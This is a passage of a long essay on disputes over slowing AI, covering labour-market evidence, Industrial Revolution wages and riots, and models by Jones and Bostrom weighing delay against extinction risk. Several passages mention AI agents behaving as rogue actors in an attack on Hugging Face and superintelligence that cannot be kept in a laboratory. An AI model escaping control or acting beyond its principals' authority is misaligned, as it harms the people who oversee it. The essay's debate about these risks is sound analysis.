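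They conclude that policy on "AI" must fail if the word doesn't refer to one class of technology. This is too strong, because "medicine" covers both aspirin and gene therapy, and regulators write different rules for different products. Their proposals don't depend on the claim. They favour laws against particular uses, such as Britain's law on models that generate images of child abuse, and want courts to apply ordinary negligence law to AI companies. They complain that after the Hugging Face attack, people discussed OpenAI's security failures as the unpredictable behaviour of rogue agents. Both descriptions could be accurate. A dog's owner may be liable for a bite they didn't command, and a company could be liable for its agents on similar grounds.

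AI protesters have a harder time naming the system they oppose than the Luddites did, because a stocking frame made only stockings. The same language model can be used to draft a letter, do a company's accounts or attack a server, so protesters have to name the use as well as the model.

### What would change each side's mind

More facts about today's models may do little to settle this debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, differ mainly on how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover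 from a failure. The podcast leans towards science and technology, so the sample may miss many critics who see AI as a con.

Those critics should change their minds if models begin to meet Epoch's full standard on most of its tasks and productivity then rises in the industries that use them most. For public services, the best evidence would be a randomised trial in which patients treated with AI did as well over several years as those who saw a doctor. If models keep scoring well on benchmarks until 2030 and output per worker still barely changes, the critics will have been right about much of the sales talk, though not about the mathematics.

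Safety advocates should become less worried if several new generations of models, trained with far more computing power, stop getting better at open-ended work. The fear of AI that rapidly improves itself depends on AI taking over the research, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early evidence that it can't yet. METR's finding that AI already speeds up the research is compatible with this, since a good assistant can do that without taking over. Safety advocates should also worry somewhat less if outside evaluators could reliably predict from their tests how a model would behave in use. An agent's high rate of wrong guesses shouldn't reassure them, because it can be wrong about history and still be good at breaking into computers.

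No test score would settle the disputes about meaning. Koçak and colleagues compared Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda's figures showed that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot. Huberman didn't dispute them, but he doubted that feeling less lonely with an artificial partner was the benefit people should be trying to measure.

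## Who gains and who loses when technology arrives quickly

Even a technology that works well and that nobody misuses can hurt people if it arrives too fast. Workers need years to learn another trade, and governments need years to write laws and open schools. Someone who accepts this can want AI slowed without thinking that it will escape control or that companies have oversold it. The longest-running test of the idea is Britain's Industrial Revolution, which both optimists and pessimists cite, the first for the wealth it created and the second for the misery it caused.

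### Wages in the Industrial Revolution

British workers may have waited about sixty years for a fair share of the gains from industrialization. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with real wages, which are adjusted for changes in prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, who described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book.

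Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology increased the demand for factories and machines, so their owners earned more. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, and once they had invested enough to meet the technology's requirements, wages began to keep up with output. If Allen is right, the inequality helped to fund the growth, and a government that had taxed the profits away might also have delayed the rise in wages.

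Other historians dispute the figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that Allen's method should have given 39 percent for the growth of output per worker, not 46. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same sixty years vary far more:

- 12 percent, from Charles Feinstein;
- 18 percent, from Feinstein's figures for money wages and Allen's own price index;
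- 35 percent, from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf;
- 46.5 percent, from Gregory Clark.

Clark estimates that wages grew faster than output, which would mean there was no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts thinks Clark's wage estimates improve on Feinstein's.

Crafts accepts the gloomier wage figures but reaches a milder conclusion than Allen. He finds that the workers' share of national income changed little, and that owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landlords. The disagreement comes from prices. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, and Britain exported a lot of it. A mill owner who paid the same money wage therefore had to sell more cloth to cover it, but a worker who spent most of that wage on food was no better off.

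Population also grew about three times as fast after 1770 as before. Crafts estimates that under earlier conditions this growth would have cut real wages by roughly a quarter by 1820. Instead they rose by about 12 percent, so the new technology may have kept workers' wages from falling.

The economy as a whole also changed slowly. By Crafts's figures, output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year in the sixty years after 1770. We can't learn much from national averages in such a period about what happens when a technology transforms an economy quickly. The cotton industry did change quickly, and two groups of its workers fared very differently.

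### Why the spinners coped and the weavers didn't

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By 1780 it took 2,000 hours, and by about 1795 only 300, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). Even change this fast doesn't necessarily cause workers severe harm. Some spinners rioted in 1779, but the protests soon died out because cheap yarn had created a huge demand for weavers, and weaving was easy to learn and paid well.

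Handloom weavers had no similar work to move to. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and because prices changed much less, they could buy less than half as much. Yet their number grew from 184,000 to 240,000. Some disliked factory discipline, but Acemoglu and Johnson think weavers stayed mainly because there was a lack of other jobs. Machines already did most of the spinning, cotton factories were hiring too few people, and no other industry was booming.

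The power loom probably explains less of the fall in handloom weavers' pay than Acemoglu and Johnson suggest. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813, compared with 212,000 handloom weavers, and the rates for a piece of cloth had been falling since about 1800. Pay probably fell at first because a boom had drawn too many people into an easy trade. The power loom spread widely in the 1820s and then kept pay from recovering.

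David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour, but he had changed his mind by 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress persuaded him, which is plausible, though no record shows the moment this happened. In an 1821 letter, Ricardo wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need workers. The spinners avoided this because there was still work that machines couldn't do.

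Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gain from a technology if it creates new tasks for them and they have the power to demand a share of the gains. British weavers had neither. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What Can the Early Industrial Revolution Teach Us About Technology and Work* applies the same reasoning to AI. On this view, a government should worry less about how fast AI arrives than about whether employers use it to replace people or to give them new tasks.

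### The Captain Swing riots

Farm labourers in southern England used to earn up to half their winter income by threshing, or beating grain loose from its husks. A horse-powered threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In 1830 labourers began smashing the machines, burning farm property and attacking local officials, often in the name of an imaginary "Captain Swing". Historians have counted more than 3,000 incidents.

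In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared the result with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in those without one.

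That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth used soil type to avoid this problem. Early machines were worth using only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so machines were rarer there. Before 1830, clay made no difference to how often people rioted. They estimate, using only the differences in machinery due to soil, that each extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

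This effect is very large, since the average parish had 0.3 riots and a direct comparison gives fewer than 0.4 riots per machine. Missing records probably explain much of the gap. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements, so each machine in the data may represent several others. The study provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

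Threshing machines had only about a third as much effect on unrest in parishes close to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. They had more effect where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call the loss of winter work rapid, but Andrew Meikle had invented the machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots, and farmers bought it in large numbers only after 1810. Labourers had plenty of warning, but it did them little good in villages with no other winter work.

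The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that struggles like this one decide whether machines spread. In his account, rulers blocked machines that replaced workers for centuries because they feared unrest. Britain industrialised once its government sided with the manufacturers and used troops against the protesters. Frey warns that people who lose from automation today might use their votes to stop it.

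The defeat of the Luddites fits Frey's argument well. The Swing riots fit less well, because people without political rights can still make machines expensive to own, and the riots may have slowed mechanisation. An earlier working-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reports that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had riots. The published article's abstract doesn't mention this finding, so it should be treated with some caution.

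Frey also relies on Allen's figures of 46 and 12 percent, which Crafts thinks exaggerate the gap. That matters little for the political argument, which depends only on some workers having lost badly, and nobody disputes that the weavers did.

### Young workers and AI

AI has spread far faster than the threshing machine did. In the summer of 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, 46 percent of American adults in one survey said they used language models at work.

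Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for AI's first effects on jobs in the records of ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or was already doing, and tracked employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell 16 percent relative to less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of experienced workers in the same exposed occupations held steady.

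Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed group was 19 percent smaller than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent by the same measure. The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

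Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. When they allow for how many graduates work in each occupation, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and it is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. They also did not find widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth.

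The best causal evidence comes from Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began selling its AI assistant Copilot to large firms in January 2023. These firms review their GitHub contracts on schedules they had set before Copilot existed, and firms whose reviews came up early were more likely to buy Copilot early. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare 5,414 firms almost as if a lottery had decided which ones got Copilot first.

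A year after the review, firms that had adopted Copilot because of it were hiring 29 percent fewer technical workers, or about 39 per quarter instead of 55. They hired roughly 40 percent fewer junior software engineers but as many experienced ones as before. Departures didn't rise, and the drop in hiring equaled less than 0.2 percent of a firm's workforce each quarter. The study can't show whether those juniors found jobs at other firms, and its data end in June 2025, before AI agents could do a day's programming by themselves. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022 to other causes.

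Several other American studies fit this picture:

- *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.
- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people take longer to find a new job, not because they lose jobs more often.
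- Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth before the pandemic would predict. The researchers behind it say that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the gap.

There is also good evidence against a general effect on employment. Fairlie and Wu's *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026) uses the government's monthly household survey to test whether new graduates faced the crisis many people expected in summer 2026. Their unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who had stopped looking but still wanted a job didn't change the result. Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI use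 and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares the same occupation across industries. Between 2022 and 2025, jobs that consist mainly of carrying out tasks didn't shrink faster in industries that had already used AI before chatbots. This comparison is weaker evidence, because an industry that employed many AI specialists in 2016 isn't necessarily one where people now use language models most.

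Most of these results are compatible. A graduate who can't get a job as a programmer and goes to work in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation in the payroll data, but she isn't counted as unemployed. AI seems to be closing off some routes into good careers without yet reducing the total number of jobs. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects this pattern to continue, with changes that are sometimes fast and painful for particular occupations but spread over years or decades, and without lasting mass unemployment.

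### The same losses over five years and over twenty

An example shows when pace matters. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers. Each year 3,000 retire, and up to 2,000 can retrain for work that pays about as well. AI then eliminates 50,000 of the jobs, and employers fill vacancies with laid-off workers before hiring newcomers.

If an occupation loses 50,000 jobs over five years, 10,000 jobs disappear each year, while only 5,000 people leave through retirement or retraining. The number out of work grows by 5,000 a year to 25,000, then takes another five years to fall back to zero. Altogether, people spend 125,000 years unemployed.

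If the same jobs disappear over twenty years, the occupation loses 2,500 a year. Since 3,000 people retire each year anyway, nobody has to lose a job or retrain. Even ten years would be enough to avoid unemployment, because retirement and retraining together could keep up with the losses.

If AI eliminates all 100,000 jobs and can also do the work people would have retrained for, the number out of work falls only as people retire.

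| Jobs lost | Over | Can retrain each year | Most people out of work at once | Out of work after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 5 years | 2,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 20 years | 2,000 (none need to) | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 5 years | None | 85,000 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 20 years | None | 40,000 | 40,000 |

If displaced workers have no other jobs to move into, 40,000 people are out of work after twenty years at either pace. The slower pace still reduces total unemployment over the two decades from 1.15 million person-years to about 400,000. Pace also hardly matters when few jobs are lost in total. An occupation can shed 10,000 jobs over five years through retirement alone.

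Slowing down also changes who loses. Without AI, employers would hire 60,000 newcomers over twenty years to replace workers who retire. If AI eliminates 50,000 jobs slowly, they hire only 10,000. If it eliminates them quickly, employers hire nobody for ten years and then 30,000 people, but 20,000 existing workers have to change careers. The slow version shifts more of the loss from people in mid-career to people who haven't started. That is probably better, because a student can choose another subject more easily than a 50-year-old can start again. But switching helps the student only if she finds out in time and the other subject leads to a job.

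The effects of AI may have appeared in hiring first because an employer who wants fewer programmers can usually wait for some to leave and not replace them. If AI improves so fast that waiting becomes expensive, layoffs should follow, and they would also affect the experienced workers who have been safe so far.

### Whether the winners could pay the losers

Optimists can reply that later generations gained enormously, and Allen's figures support them. Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. If the whole Industrial Revolution had happened twenty years later, workers in 1900 would have earned about a quarter less than they did. That would have been a loss to tens of millions of people, while the weavers and their families numbered perhaps a million. (New medicines that arrive late cost lives as well as wages.)

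This is a strong argument about total gains, but a weaver who went hungry in 1820 didn't benefit from his great-grandson's higher wages. Joel Mokyr and colleagues, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, note that by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the rise in productivity. It also isn't clear that helping the weavers would have meant delaying all new technology. Parliament could have restricted power looms for ten years and left steam engines and railways alone.

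If the gains are large enough, though, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead, without slowing the technology. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if such compensation is possible, whether or not anyone pays it. Compensating the weavers was possible. Making up the lost pay of the 184,000 people who were weaving in 1806 would have cost about £5.6 million a year by 1820, or roughly 2 percent of national income. England and Wales were already spending up to £8 million a year on poor relief. Nobody paid the weavers, because those who would have had to pay controlled Parliament.

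A group too weak to win compensation is usually too weak to win a slower pace. The weavers petitioned for help repeatedly and got neither. If a group had enough votes to slow AI, it could probably get money instead, and everyone else could still enjoy the technology.

Compensation for AI would be harder to organise in one respect. A weaver knew what he had lost, and so does a laid-off accountant, but a graduate who never got an interview can't prove that AI was the reason. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, does nothing for someone who has never had a job. Help would therefore have to go to young people generally, or to everyone. Compensating workers in other countries would also be difficult. Raymond and Dillon found that adopting Copilot slowed hiring in India at least as much as at the firms' headquarters, but the Indian government can't easily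 tax an American AI company to pay Indian programmers.

Cash may also be the wrong way to help workers who lose their jobs. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment rather than pay people for lost jobs. As Irwin and Brown report, he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Workers with several job offers can demand better conditions, which gives them some of the bargaining power the weavers lacked. His plan would work best while there are still many jobs that humans do better than machines or that people prefer a human to do. Caregiving may remain one of them for a long time.

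### When defences fall behind

Money and jobs would not protect people against a new weapon or a new kind of fraud. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (November 2026), Gabe and Adam Shimi argue that each technology brings a period in which harmful uses develop faster than the defences against them, and that these periods now overlap. Their argument is about how much change a society can absorb at once, so it applies even if each technology would be manageable alone.

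Such periods can be long. Henry Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but the American government didn't require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Armies first used poison gas on a large scale in 1915, and governments agreed to ban its use in war ten years later.

Suppose people need 15 years to build defences against each new technology. If a dangerous one arrives every 30 years, they are exposed half the time, and only to one danger. If one arrives every five years, they face three at once, and the same legislators, police and engineers have to deal with all of them. People would be equally safe if the technologies came more slowly, as they would if AI were slowed, or if defences were built faster, which is the aim of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc. AI could help with defence by finding flaws in software. But somebody still has to install the repairs on every hospital computer, and a parliament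 still needs months to pass a law, so the parts of a defence that depend on people will probably lag furthest behind.

New technologies have overlapped before, however. Between 1890 and 1920 people had to adapt to cars, aircraft, radio, poison gas and electricity in their homes. It is hard to show that more technologies are arriving at once today, because the count depends on whether AI is one technology or fifty. People also tend to build defences only after seeing the harm, as they did with seat belts. If a company keeps a model in the laboratory for five years, outsiders may learn little about how to defend themselves against it. Releasing it gradually, to a few users at first, would let them find problems while the damage was still small.

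## What delay would cost and whether AI can be slowed

If AI would save lives, some people would die because we delayed it to build defences. Andreessen focuses on these deaths, while safety advocates focus on the people a delay might save. We need rough estimates of both numbers to compare them.

### A break-even sum for people alive today

Suppose AI would avert a share f of the D deaths that occur in the world each year. Delaying it by T years then costs f × D × T lives. If the delay also lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, the expected number of lives it saves is that reduction multiplied by N, the world's population. The delay breaks even when the chance of extinction falls by

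f × D × T / N.

If AI would prevent half of the world's 60 million deaths a year, delaying it by one year would mean 30 million deaths that it could have prevented. With a population of 8.2 billion, the delay would save as many lives in expectation as it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share of deaths AI would prevent or can measure the change in risk.

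| Share of deaths AI would avert | Delay | Lives the delay costs | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| 50% | 6 months | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| 50% | 1 year | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 100% | 1 year | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| 50% | 10 years | 300 million | 3.7 points |

The cut in risk needed to justify a delay grows in proportion to the delay's length, but the benefit probably doesn't, since researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. A good argument for a one-year delay therefore doesn't by itself justify a ten-year one. Someone who puts the total risk at 3 percent can't justify the ten-year delay in the table even if it would eliminate the risk.

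A one-year delay would push back the whole rollout of AI-enabled medicine by a year. If AI would eventually avert half of all deaths, the delay would lead to about 30 million more deaths, spread over the years of the rollout because no medicine reaches everybody in its first year. The number would be lower if ordinary medicine would have saved some of those people anyway.

Counting deaths also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at 20. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure for a one-year delay would fall from 0.37 to about 0.09 points. But if AI cured ageing, extinction would also deprive everyone of a very long life, and the figure would return to roughly 0.37.

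Each camp disputes a different part of the formula. Andreessen would set f high, and Guillaume Verdon, who puts the risk of extinction near zero, would say a delay has nothing to reduce. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna would set f close to zero because they doubt that chatbots will do much for medicine. Longtermists reject N because it leaves out future generations. Counting even 100 billion future people lowers the break-even cut for one year to 0.03 points. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept the whole formula and still support a 50-year halt, which would break even if it cut about 18 points from a risk they consider close to 100 percent.

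Gavin Mueller would object to measuring everything in deaths, because the sum ignores pay and control over work.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The sum also leaves out wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He chose a very high growth rate to be generous about AI's benefits, and he admits that he made up the risk figure.

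People in the model should keep using AI until they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption. That multiple is the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so their multiple is now about six. It rises as they get richer, because someone who already has three cars gains less from a fourth and more from another year to enjoy them.

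How long people should use AI therefore depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
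| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio falls to five. That is below six, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever of these values γ has.

When γ is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better. In a second model, where the risk comes all at once and the economy would have grown by 2 percent a year without AI, people should turn down infinite consumption if the chance of extinction is above 7.1 percent.

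The acceptable risk is much higher if AI also extends life. In the second model, with γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, that limit rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. Andreessen's argument about cures is therefore much better than his argument about abundance, at least for people who are already comfortable. Someone very poor gains far more from growth and could reasonably accept a larger risk for it.

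Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the extinction risk that people should accept from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people care more about later generations, who would lose everything. If AI also lengthens life, those generations gain from it too. In one version of his model, Jones finds that people who barely discount the future should accept a risk above 90 percent. I doubt that many longtermists would agree. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones notes that many people feel these are very different.

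He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which is what advocates of a slowdown want.

### Bostrom on when to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that long delays in developing superintelligence are usually a mistake. This surprised some readers, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread the fear of uncontrolled AI. He considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

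He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because a person who declines to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He prefers to compare building it to operating on a heart patient who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it.

In his simplest model, people today can expect another 40 years of life. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

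(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure depends on adding up years regardless of who gets them. A launch that was certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would also pass the test, because 1,400 years for each of the other three averages 42 years per person. Bostrom then considers models in which extra years lose some of their value, which makes people more cautious, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

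The timing model adds safety research. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let research reduce that chance at a steady rate r. A person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if this comes out negative. Suppose research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait about nine years. If it starts at 20 percent, they should wait about eight months, and below roughly 19 percent they shouldn't wait at all. Very slow research also favours an early launch, since waiting then achieves little. If research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the formula recommends launching immediately even at a risk of 50 percent.

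Bostrom's formula overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes too high a death rate. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, he has to set that rate at 2.5 percent a year, or about 205 million deaths. By his own daily count, the real figure is about 62 million, or 0.76 percent of the population, because most people alive today aren't old. With the real rate, waiting is worthwhile at any starting risk above about 6 percent. Someone who put the risk at 10 percent should wait nearly five years, whereas with Bostrom's rate they shouldn't wait at all. The correction matters less for long delays because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers found a median risk estimate of 5 to 10 percent, so the correction affects the advice for much of the range that people in the field consider plausible.

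Bostrom also asks when during development a pause would help most. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of nearly everything people can do, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. Safety progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, fairly fast for about a year, and slower after that. He therefore recommends a short pause at that point, usually of months or a few years, and summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, people should speed up the earlier stages of development.

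This timing suits researchers, but companies would have to stop when they were closest to an enormous profit, and governments when they were closest to a military advantage. This timing also assumes that researchers can safely keep the system in a laboratory while they study it, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Amodei wants the extra time earlier, before models reach a critical level.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring it. A reader on the forum LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper's calculation as though it supported acceleration, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one component of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament".

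The surgery comparison is also weak on consent. A heart patient decides for himself, whereas a few companies or governments would decide on superintelligence for everybody, including people who wanted to wait. Bostrom recognises that an 80-year-old with cancer has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and he thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. But the old and the sick could also ask for faster approval of new medicines, which puts nobody else at risk.

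### What earlier delays cost

Precaution has probably killed people before, though the estimates are less certain than the people who quote them suggest. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity within months. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution as coal plants ran more. The World Health Organization estimated in 2005 that the Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. By these estimates, the closures saved lives only if they prevented an accident on that scale about every four years.

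The economists estimated those 1,100 deaths by modelling how power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then applying a statistical link between air pollution and mortality. Their published version in 2022 put the total cost at 3 to 8 billion euros a year, well below the working paper's 12 billion dollars. Other estimates of Chernobyl's death toll are several times higher than 4,000. Defenders of the phase-out also argue that it helped win political support for wind and solar power, which have since replaced a lot of coal. Even so, it is hard to find plausible numbers under which closing the reactors before the coal plants was good for public health.

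The dispute over golden rice is harder to settle. In 2000, scientists announced that they had engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. In 2006, Alexander Stein, H.P.S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim estimated that golden rice could save about 5,000 to 40,000 lives a year in India. The range is wide because researchers knew little about how many families would eat the rice and how much of the vitamin they would absorb. In 2014, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade of delay.

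Their calculation assumes that farmers could have been growing the rice all that time. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that breeders still hadn't produced a version that yielded well enough, so the opposition of Greenpeace and others wasn't the main obstacle. Supporters reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding as well. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court there revoked the permit in 2024. Opponents probably caused some children's deaths, but it would be unfair to blame them for the whole 1.4 million years.

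With both German nuclear power and golden rice, people could describe the product they were giving up. A German reactor generated a known amount of electricity, whereas the cures that AI might discover are still a forecast. The feared harm was also limited. A reactor accident can ruin a region, and nobody seriously expected golden rice to cause human extinction. We can therefore learn more from these examples about what is lost through restraint than about whether that loss is justified for superintelligence.

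### What made restraint work before

Societies have held back technologies that engineers knew how to build. Four cases differ in ways that matter for AI:

| | Cost of taking part | Who could do it | Visible to outsiders? | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars per reactor | A few dozen countries | Yes | Some, as a source of bomb material |
| Human cloning | Low, for a fertility laboratory | Many laboratories | Hardly, before a birth | None |
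| Gene-splicing in 1975 | Low | A growing number of biology laboratories | Hardly | High, for biological weapons |
| Supersonic airliners | Billions to develop | A few manufacturers | Yes, and very audible | Little |
| The strongest AI models | Billions per model | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Data centres yes, research no | Very high |

Bans on human cloning have been the most complete success. Dozens of countries have them, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby, even though Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. But these bans are easy to keep because few people want a clone, most infertile couples have better options, and the Scottish team needed 277 attempts to get one sheep.

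Supersonic travel attracted too few customers. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003 in very small numbers. The ban removed most of the profitable routes, though high fuel costs might have ended the aircraft's use anyway. Air forces kept flying supersonic jets throughout. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to repeal the ban, so even a restriction that has lasted half a century may not be permanent.

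Biologists showed that scientists can pause their own research. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, they replaced the suspension with rules that prohibited some experiments and set precautions for others. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* notes that regulators later relaxed some of the rules, but research never became as free as before. The pause worked partly because a small profession controlled the field, commercial interests were few, and a government could withdraw public grants. However, it didn't stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

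Of the technologies that have been slowed, nuclear power is the closest to AI in cost and visibility. Reactors in the United States were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent now. But the slowdown was mainly Western, and China is building more reactors than any other country.

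Demand and military value make AI much harder to slow than its cost and visibility alone would suggest. Training one of the strongest models takes tens of thousands of advanced chips and an enormous electricity supply, and neither is easy to hide. But more than a billion people use AI, and no government wants its rival to have better cyberweapons. Military value doesn't rule out agreement, however. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors count each other's missiles. This suggests that governments could limit the largest training runs if they could count the chips. There is much less precedent for a permanent ban on something so useful.

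### Whether China would overtake

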